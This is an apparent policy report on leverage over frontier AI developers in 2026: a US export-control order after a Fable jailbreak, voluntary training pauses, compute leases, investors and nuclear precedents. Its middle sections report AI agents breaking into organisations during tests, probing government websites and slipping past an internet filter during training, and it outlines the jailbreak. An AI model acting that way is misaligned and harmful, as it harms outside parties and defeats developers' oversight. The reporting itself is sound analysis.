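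On Friday 12 June, according to the government, officials asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before imposing the control. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that they imposed it "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Michael later said that the company was under export controls within two hours of refusing. Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

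The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

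### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government said little in public about the danger. Bloomberg, which obtained Lutnick's letter, reported that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Freifeld reported that Lutnick did warn of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. According to Gold, the government feared that the jailbreak gave ordinary Fable users the abilities of Mythos.

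Anthropic called the finding minor. In its first statement, it described the technique as asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and said this had turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, which the first statement left out. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

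This comparison is the most specific public evidence on either side. If it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back, and the tests cover only what the Amazon researchers had obtained so far. Officials might reasonably have worried that a more persistent attacker could get more from the same technique.

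The government's later conduct suggests that it thought the risk was fixable. The day after the order, Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would solve the problem and return Fable to general release, which is roughly what happened. The two sides disagreed about whether Fable's safeguards were good enough for release, but neither claimed that Anthropic had trained the model unsafely.

### What the order covered

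The order required Anthropic to get a licence for any "export, reexport, or transfer" of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included "deemed exports", in which a company inside the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national and the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The order did not limit computing power or require safety tests during training. It named only those two models, so Anthropic could apparently have started training a successor immediately.

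However, Anthropic could not have used all its staff on the two named models, because the ban included its own foreign employees. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the ban stopped even Canadians and Britons at the company from doing research and development. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, pointed out that applying the same rule to every developer might make building frontier models illegal, because so many foreigners work on them.

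The Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction after two weeks. The restriction had taken away part of the company's workforce overnight, which no landlord or chipmaker can do. Officials could slow a training run by applying the same method to a model still in training, although the American staff could continue working.

The legal case for such a restriction may be stronger than the case for the customer ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who types a question and reads an answer never receives the model's weights, design or source code. An employee who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology.

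### Why the legal basis was doubtful

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. No earlier letter about a particular AI model is known.

Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos's hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for using the second power. But the law firm found no precedent for using it against every foreign person, whatever their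 country or purpose.

A more basic question was whether using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

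The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* doubts the argument would succeed. Export law doesn't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from the program to its source code.

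Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. By then Anthropic had been complying for eleven days. A developer that faces criminal penalties and is preparing to sell shares has good reason to comply with an order before challenging it. An order with doubtful legal authority can therefore restrain a developer for weeks, which is long enough to disrupt a product launch but only a fraction of a long training run.

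### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let the company provide Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners, including their foreign employees. Bove puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

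Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the government ordered the models withdrawn, and found both extraordinarily strong.

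Anthropic also committed to giving officials earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to helping test them. It will tell the government about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. These are useful conditions on release, but evaluators who see a model only after it is finished are too late to stop its training.

On 26 June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order, and it released the model more widely in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

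In the bargaining model, the action against Anthropic raised p, the probability other developers assigned to the government carrying out its next threat. But the government had asked OpenAI for only a short delay, and a developer that gives up a few weeks of sales might not give up a training run on which it thinks its future depends.

### The due-process objection

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said this order met none of those standards.

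Four members of Congress shared some of the concern. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick who had evaluated Fable, whether rival models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade him to lift the order. One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

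Kessler confirmed in July that other departments had not reviewed the order. A normal licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but he said an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A Republican member, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

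The best defence of the order is that it was fast. An official who believes that hackers could have a powerful new tool within hours can't hold a public hearing, and publishing the reasons might teach others the technique. But the government could have acted at once and allowed a review later, as Lieu's bill would. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the period after the first evening, when Anthropic still had no published standard to meet and its customers had no remedy.

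Some observers suspected that the order was punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Albergotti raised the possibility the night the government issued the order. The government's similar request to OpenAI and the fairly quick settlement count against this, but the evidence was secret, so outsiders could not rule it out.

Weak procedure would be a bigger problem if a government tried to stop training. Customers lost access for 18 days because of a mistaken order against Fable, but wrongly halting a training run could waste months of work on thousands of chips. Clear criteria would also make the threat of a shutdown more effective, since developers can't plan training runs to avoid one without knowing what would cause it.

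### How allied governments reacted

The order made no exception for allies. Britain asked for one and the United States refused, according to DW. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that nobody would buy models that could be switched off overnight and promised more money for French AI.

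The European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Canada's leader cited the risk of depending on a few American companies.

Most of these governments wanted access to the models. Few of the politicians who commented asked how Anthropic had trained them, and some drew the opposite lesson to the one a safety advocate would draw. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building capable AI (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). French politicians called for less dependence on foreign technology, and many reactions across Europe focused on the French developer Mistral. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power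 with countries such as Canada and Britain.

Researchers disagreed about whether Europe could build its own frontier models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for a joint European effort like the one that created Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable. He recommended securing access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, also think most countries can achieve only partial independence. They suggest negotiated guarantees of access, local control over running models, and freely downloadable models as a fallback.

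Both responses could make it harder to halt unsafe training later. If Europe created more frontier developers, more training runs would take place outside American control and more governments would have a national champion to protect. If it followed Röttger's advice, it would use its bargaining power to obtain American models and have less left for demands about how developers make them. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, similarly told Nolan that the order might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI.

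Participants at the summit also showed some interest in common rules. Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards, and Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, said the participants agreed that "we need something". This falls far short of an agreement under which one country could ask another to stop a training run.

### When developers paused their own training

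The break-in at Hugging Face, a month after the order, was more serious. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test and wrongly thought the test environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and they reject the common description of the models as having gone rogue.

OpenAI responded in August by announcing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

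Anthropic disclosed similar trouble on 30 July, when it said that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

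OpenAI paused training again in September, this time more widely. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run got past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

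No government is known to have ordered any of these pauses, though the companies were under pressure. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. The research groups METR and Redwood published outside investigations in August, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. Lieu's bill was before the House, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers. The public record does not show whether the companies would have paused for as long without this attention.

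Unlike an outside supplier, the developers could see what their models were doing during training, and they could stop a run at every site without worrying about spare capacity or replacement chips. The disadvantage is that the developer also decides when it is safe to continue. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and just over three weeks later another of its agents went outside its permitted limits.

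The conditions Anthropic had accepted in June would have done little about such incidents, because they mostly concern checks on a model before its public release. A model could attack someone during development, before officials received the finished version for testing. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly complain that regulators focus on the terms of release and pay too little attention to how companies contain and operate their models.

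### A voluntary accord and a threat of more controls

The government's next steps left decisions about training with the companies. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could still be useful if the companies gave it access during training and let it report unfavourable findings to someone with the power to act.

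On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). It will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, which could give officials some of the evidence they now lack. But it seems unlikely to recommend a pause, since Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", the force's stated aims include keeping America in the lead, and Trump had just promised never to "stifle" AI.

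Michael, a vice chair of the force, was more threatening when he spoke to The Information, a technology publication, on 19 October. He said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep uncooperative AI companies in line, and cited the action against Anthropic as proof that the government would use them. He also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department. According to Stan, he suggested that developers that ask the government to stop them because their work is dangerous really want to keep rivals from reaching the same goal first.

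That suspicion makes a general halt harder to arrange. A developer that fears being overtaken has good reason to want the same limit on everyone, and its request will look much the same whether the developer is worried about safety or competition.

Michael promised that the administration would act urgently "should there ever be a real issue". By then, OpenAI's models had already broken into another company and probed government websites. The government is not known to have ordered OpenAI to stop any training run.

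## What compute landlords and investors have done with their leverage

A company that rents computers to an AI developer, or owns part of it, can pressure the developer without having any legal power over it. It can withhold computers or money, or take its concerns to the government, as Amazon apparently did over Anthropic's Fable model. No landlord or investor is known to have withdrawn support to stop a training run, so the evidence comes from cases where they used their leverage for other reasons.

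### The SpaceX lease

In May 2026 Anthropic needed computing capacity sooner than Amazon and Google could deliver it, according to The Tech Portal. SpaceX had spare capacity because it had moved much of its Grok training to a newer site, Colossus II. It rented Anthropic all of the original Colossus in Memphis, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. The lease soon extended to part of Colossus II. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* puts the total at about 325,000 chips.

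SpaceX had to disclose the terms of its computing deal with Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to the passage of SpaceX's S-1 reproduced by Willison (2026). Bloomberg calculated the total at nearly $45 billion in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the companies had enlarged the deal to a maximum of $120.5 billion through 2029. The rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

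The maximum is not guaranteed. Neither company can cancel before January or March 2027, depending on the agreement, but after that either can leave on 90 days' written notice, so the agreements could end as early as late April and late June 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had asked for a short commitment so that it could take the chips back if its own needs rose sharply. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" if that happened.

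Anthropic's other landlords have less freedom to end their contracts. Infobae reports that the company's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. A host that wanted to withdraw over unsafe training would have to show that the training broke the contract, which would be hard unless the contract mentions safety.

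### The reported right to reclaim the computers

Before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic's Claude models "misanthropic" and "evil". He then spent a week with the company's senior staff and said nobody had set off his "evil detector". NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) reported that the contract "allegedly" had a "Humanity Clause", under which SpaceX could reclaim the computers if Claude harmed humanity.

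Only Musk's statement appears to support this. SpaceX's S-1 gives the lease's price, term and notice period, but no right to evict Anthropic at once. Press accounts of Anthropic's filing give the spending limit, the fixed periods and the notice, but don't mention such a right either. The clause may still exist in an unpublished part of the agreements. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX argued in June to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, that it could leave the agreements out of its filing, citing the 90-day exit. But the right would matter a great deal to anyone buying Anthropic's shares, so one would expect Anthropic to warn them about it.

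Even if the clause exists, it would be a poor tool for halting unsafe training. As reported, it depends on what Claude does, but a model can be dangerous to train long before it does any harm. Nothing public explains what counts as harming humanity, or who decides. If SpaceX decides, a competitor would be judging Anthropic. NDTV suggests that Musk might invoke the clause over answers he considers "woke". A failed safety test would be a more workable trigger. Anthropic has already given six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, so outsiders could report a failure.

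Elon Musk's SpaceX had a plausible reason to object in July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. SpaceX is not known to have done so, and the two companies were still signing or amending agreements as late as October. In November, when someone on X suggested to Musk that Anthropic might build the superintelligence it feared, he joked that the most entertaining outcome was the most likely.

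### Who depends on whom

The lease has helped raise the AI division's share of SpaceX's revenue from about 17 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to about 52 per cent in the third. In the first quarter, the division brought in $818 million of the company's $4.7 billion revenue, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the third, it brought in $7.6 billion, mostly rent, out of $14.6 billion, CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reported.

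Udinmwen (2026) writes in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* that SpaceX earns more than half of its revenue from renting out computers. That estimate is probably a little too high, because the AI division also includes Grok and the social network X. If those two earned about as much in the third quarter as the whole division did in the first, rent came to roughly $6.7 billion, or 46 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

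SpaceX attributed 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about $5 billion. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be almost half of SpaceX's revenue if the rest stayed the same.

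SpaceX also needs the money. AI accounted for $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, and Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars* reports that Musk has said the company is borrowing to buy chips. Losing Anthropic would hurt less if SpaceX could quickly rent the chips to someone else, but few customers could take over a lease this large. Its other tenants include Google, which reportedly pays about $920 million a month, and the startup Reflection AI. If SpaceX used the chips for Grok instead, it would earn no rent from them.

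Anthropic depends on SpaceX at least as much. It spent $5.6 billion on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026, and it will owe SpaceX alone $9.3 billion a quarter once SpaceX delivers the full capacity. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors of a significant risk to both training and serving its models if it can't secure enough capacity.

Under the bargaining rule, the lease gives Anthropic more to lose but makes a threat from SpaceX less believable. When an unconfirmed report in November claimed that Anthropic would leave by mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either side had given notice.

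An eviction might also have little effect on Anthropic's training. Shortly after the deal, Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, said that the company was about to increase Claude inference on Colossus, Techopedia reported. Anthropic also raised its customers' usage limits. It may now use some of the leased chips for training, but it could lose those that serve customers without cutting its training.

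### What the large investors own

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, host it, buy from it and compete with it. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest equity investors and largest revenue counterparties, so if either pulled back, it would damage Anthropic's sales and disrupt its ownership.

Amazon has agreed to invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic, part of it only if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment, a marketplace for private shares. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, more than three times the promised investment, and Amazon may also gain on its shares. Microsoft made a similar deal in November 2025, when it agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of its cloud services. An investor that also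 sells cloud services to a developer earns more when the developer trains and sells more models.

A large stake in Anthropic gives an investor little say in how it is run. BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* reports that Google owns about 14 per cent of the company, without voting rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, ultimately elects a majority of the board. Similarly, Microsoft received about 27 per cent of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI's directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

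These arrangements are meant to stop investors from overruling a cautious board. But they also leave an investor who wants more caution than the board does with no vote to enforce it, so the trustees or directors would have to agree.

Microsoft had one publicly known right over safety at OpenAI. By 2023 the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of their most capable models. The board had authority over release but not training, and Microsoft did not always respect it. In 2024 the company admitted to the *New York Times* that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's prior review.

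Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of states, have also bought into frontier developers. Besides the UAE's MGX, they include Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority, which both own part of Anthropic. None has disclosed a contractual right over how a developer trains its models. In a July 2025 message to staff, which *Wired* obtained, Dario Amodei worried that the prospect of investment in later rounds could give Gulf states some soft power over Anthropic, and he wanted their money without any other commitments. He was mainly concerned about pressure to build data centres in the Gulf, but those states could in principle use the same soft power to demand safer training.

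This influence shrinks as the developer earns more. Anthropic made an operating profit of $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, although it had a small loss over the first half of the year. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an unhappy investor can sell them, which may lower the share price but doesn't reduce the company's cash.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff and main investor

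On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to humanity rather than shareholders. That control formally gave them more power over OpenAI's training than any outsider had.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board and learned of the decision just before the public did. It still had influence, because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft had reportedly paid out only a fraction of its latest investment, much of which was to come as computing time. Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that the company had the people, computers and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

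Two days after the dismissal, Nadella offered to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new research group. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Many also had money at stake, since investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days of dismissing Altman, the board agreed to his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

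Microsoft's influence is hard to separate from the staff's. Microsoft's offer meant that the hundreds of people threatening to leave had jobs to go to, and without their letter Microsoft would have gained only two executives and left OpenAI largely intact. Together they could have moved most of the company's expertise to an owner that already had the computers and the licence, leaving the directors in charge of very little.

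The board had not been trying to halt a training run. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review for OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her complaint concerns the board's ability to oversee safety and doesn't show that any particular model was unsafe.

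The case still matters for proposals that rely on a developer's own board, because a board that ordered a halt could also face employees with valuable shares and an investor ready to continue the work elsewhere. Microsoft's leverage was effective because it offered to keep the work going, which gave staff a reason to cooperate. An investor that wanted to stop the work would have needed employees to give up their income, or at least to stay and accept the delay.

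### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft has also shown that a cloud company can cut off a state customer. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was collecting millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank and storing recordings on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. A review published in May had found no evidence of a breach, but after the newspaper report the company hired outside lawyers to look again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He explained that investigators had used Microsoft's own business records and had not read the customer's data. The records supported parts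 of the newspaper report, including the amount of storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands.

By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings, an archive of up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands. The *Guardian*'s sources said it did so in early August, within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so the destination is unconfirmed. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

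Microsoft could enforce its terms against a customer whose data it couldn't read, but only after journalists told it where to look. Its investigation took about six weeks, which was more than enough time for the customer to move its archive elsewhere. A developer with access to other chips could move even more easily, since a leading model's weights are tiny compared with that archive.

The withdrawal may still have done some good. The unit lost the AI tools it had been using and had the trouble of moving, and other customers learned that Microsoft might enforce the rule. But nobody has shown that the surveillance decreased.

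### How the cases compare

| Case | Lever | Demand | Result | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Anthropic, 2026 | Lease that either side can end from early 2027; unconfirmed harm clause | None known about training | The companies enlarged the lease | More compute available for it |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Computers, unpaid investment, jobs for staff | Continue the work under Altman | Altman returned and most of the board left | No known interruption |
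| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Cloud storage and AI services | End mass surveillance of civilians | Microsoft disabled some services; the data had reportedly moved | None; not a training case |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2026 | Information given to officials | No public demand | The government restricted two finished models | No direct halt; some staff lost access for two weeks |

Microsoft got what it wanted from OpenAI because the staff wanted the same thing and OpenAI had no other computers ready. The surveillance unit disagreed with Microsoft and apparently had another provider available. A developer in the middle of a valuable training run would also disagree with its landlord, though it might have more trouble finding enough chips elsewhere.

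### Whether financiers gain more from caution or speed

Investors have a reason to limit risk, since a disaster could destroy the company they own. A large fund may also hold shares in banks, airlines and hospitals that a failed AI system could damage. But investors also profit if their developer releases a better model before its rivals do, which a delay could prevent.

A simple calculation shows how these motives can conflict. Suppose a risky training run will add G to the value of an investor's holdings if it goes well and cost the investor L if it ends in disaster. If the probability of disaster is q, the investor favours the run when

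(1 − q)G > qL, which is the same as q < G / (G + L)

Suppose the developer is worth $1,000 billion, success would add $200 billion, and disaster would make its shares worthless. An investor who owns nothing else would accept any risk of disaster below 200/1,200, or about 17 per cent. The size of the stake makes no difference, because it changes the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

If the disaster would also do $5,000 billion of damage to everyone else, then counting all the losses, the run is worthwhile only if the risk is below 200/6,200, or about 3 per cent. At risks between 3 and 17 per cent, the investor wants the run even though the world as a whole should refuse it.

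A diversified investor would be somewhat more careful. A fund that owned 10 per cent of the developer and bore 1 per cent of the outside damage would gain $20 billion from success and lose $150 billion in a disaster, so it would refuse the run if the risk of disaster were above about 12 per cent. This supports the claim that large funds have reason to restrain developers, but the fund's limit is still four times as high as the world's. The example leaves out the public benefits of a better model, which would raise the acceptable risk, and the deaths a disaster might cause, which would lower it.

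A landlord with no shares in its tenant has different interests. It collects the same rent whether a run produces a safe model or a dangerous one, and if the developer fails, it can look for another tenant. Its main risk is a disaster that damages its own reputation, leads to a lawsuit or brings strict regulation for the whole industry. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, which gives it a reason to slow Anthropic down. But Udinmwen reports Musk's warning that renting out computers could be more profitable than developing new AI, which suggests that the rent is the stronger motive for now.

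The cases mostly support the claim that financiers gain from speed. Microsoft helped restore a chief executive under whom OpenAI was growing quickly, and it had earlier tested a model without waiting for the safety review. SpaceX has rented a competitor more and more chips. Amazon's warning is the best evidence against the claim, because Amazon risked harming a business that it partly owned and earned money from hosting. But Amazon was reporting a flaw in a product already on sale, and it didn't have to give up a customer to do so. Microsoft also gave up fairly little when it acted against the Israeli unit, since it kept its other military contracts.

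Legislators could try to bring investors' interests closer to the public's by making developers pay for the damage they cause. Democrats in Congress plan to pursue bills on corporate liability and independent testing from January 2027, according to IBTimes UK. Liability would give shareholders a reason to prevent accidents that the company could survive. It would give them less reason to prevent the disaster in the example, because that would make their shares worthless anyway, and shareholders can't normally lose more than they invested. Compulsory insurance might have more effect, because the developer would have to pay the premium before it began training, and an insurer that might face a very large claim would have good reason to ask for test results first.

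## What supplier and patron states achieved over nuclear programmes

Governments have been trying to restrain other countries' nuclear programmes since the 1950s, often after helping to start them. The United States, Canada and France sold reactors and fuel for civilian use, and the United States also defended some of the buyers. None of these suppliers controlled everything a programme needed, so their efforts are the longest record of partial leverage over a dangerous technology.

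A country can make a nuclear bomb from plutonium or from highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the fuel. An enrichment plant makes highly enriched uranium without a reactor. A country that has only reactors can generate electricity but can't make its own bomb material, so most of the bargaining was about reprocessing and enrichment.

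### India's reactor from Canada

In 1956 Canada agreed to build a research reactor near Bombay as aid to India, and the United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use the reactor, which became known as CIRUS, only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier secured a right to inspect it.

India learned to make the fuel itself and opened its own reprocessing plant in the mid-1960s. By then the suppliers could do little to keep India from obtaining plutonium by withholding supplies. They could only threaten India's civilian programme, which still relied on Canadian designs and American fuel. Washington told India in 1970 that a nuclear explosion of any kind would break India's promise of peaceful use. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned in 1971 that a test would make Canada reconsider its nuclear cooperation.

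India exploded a device containing plutonium from the CIRUS reactor on 18 May 1974. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking any promise. American intelligence had given no warning. In the 1950s the suppliers had been more interested in spreading civilian nuclear power and winning influence in India than in guarding against a bomb. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) reports that even in the early 1970s Nixon's administration generally gave the spread of nuclear weapons low priority.

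Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. India finished its power reactors without Canadian help, years late, and ran CIRUS, the research reactor Canada had supplied, until 2010. The suppliers made the civilian programme slower and more expensive, but they couldn't take back the reactor or the plutonium it had produced.

### South Korea's French reprocessing plant

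India's test embarrassed Canada and made other suppliers more cautious, which helped when South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant. President Park Chung Hee had doubted American protection since 1970, when the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes how Park started a secret weapons programme, Project 890, and negotiated with France for a small plant. American officials calculated that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

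The search for foreign technology exposed Park's programme. In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul had only a "visceral feeling" that military planners wanted a bomb. That autumn American intelligence learned of the talks with France, and a French diplomat confirmed them. In early 1975 Richard Lawless, a CIA officer, discovered the secret programme, according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017).

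The United States asked South Korea to cancel the contract, and South Korea refused in September 1975 and again in October. South Korean officials said the plant was for study and asked why the United States didn't object to Japan buying a much larger one from France.

*Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a secret memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, recommended a stronger but still limited threat. If South Korea went ahead with its reprocessing plans, the United States would withdraw a request to Congress for $249 million in credits for a power reactor. It would keep supplying fuel under existing contracts and would not threaten the military alliance. Habib and Lord thought Seoul was partly bluffing, but acknowledged that the more South Korea could turn to other nuclear suppliers, the less leverage the United States had.

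Canada and France were the most likely alternative suppliers. Canada dropped talks about selling South Korea a CIRUS-type research reactor. It also refused to sell power reactors until South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. Canada and the United States each obtained a veto over reprocessing fuel used in the reactors it had supplied.

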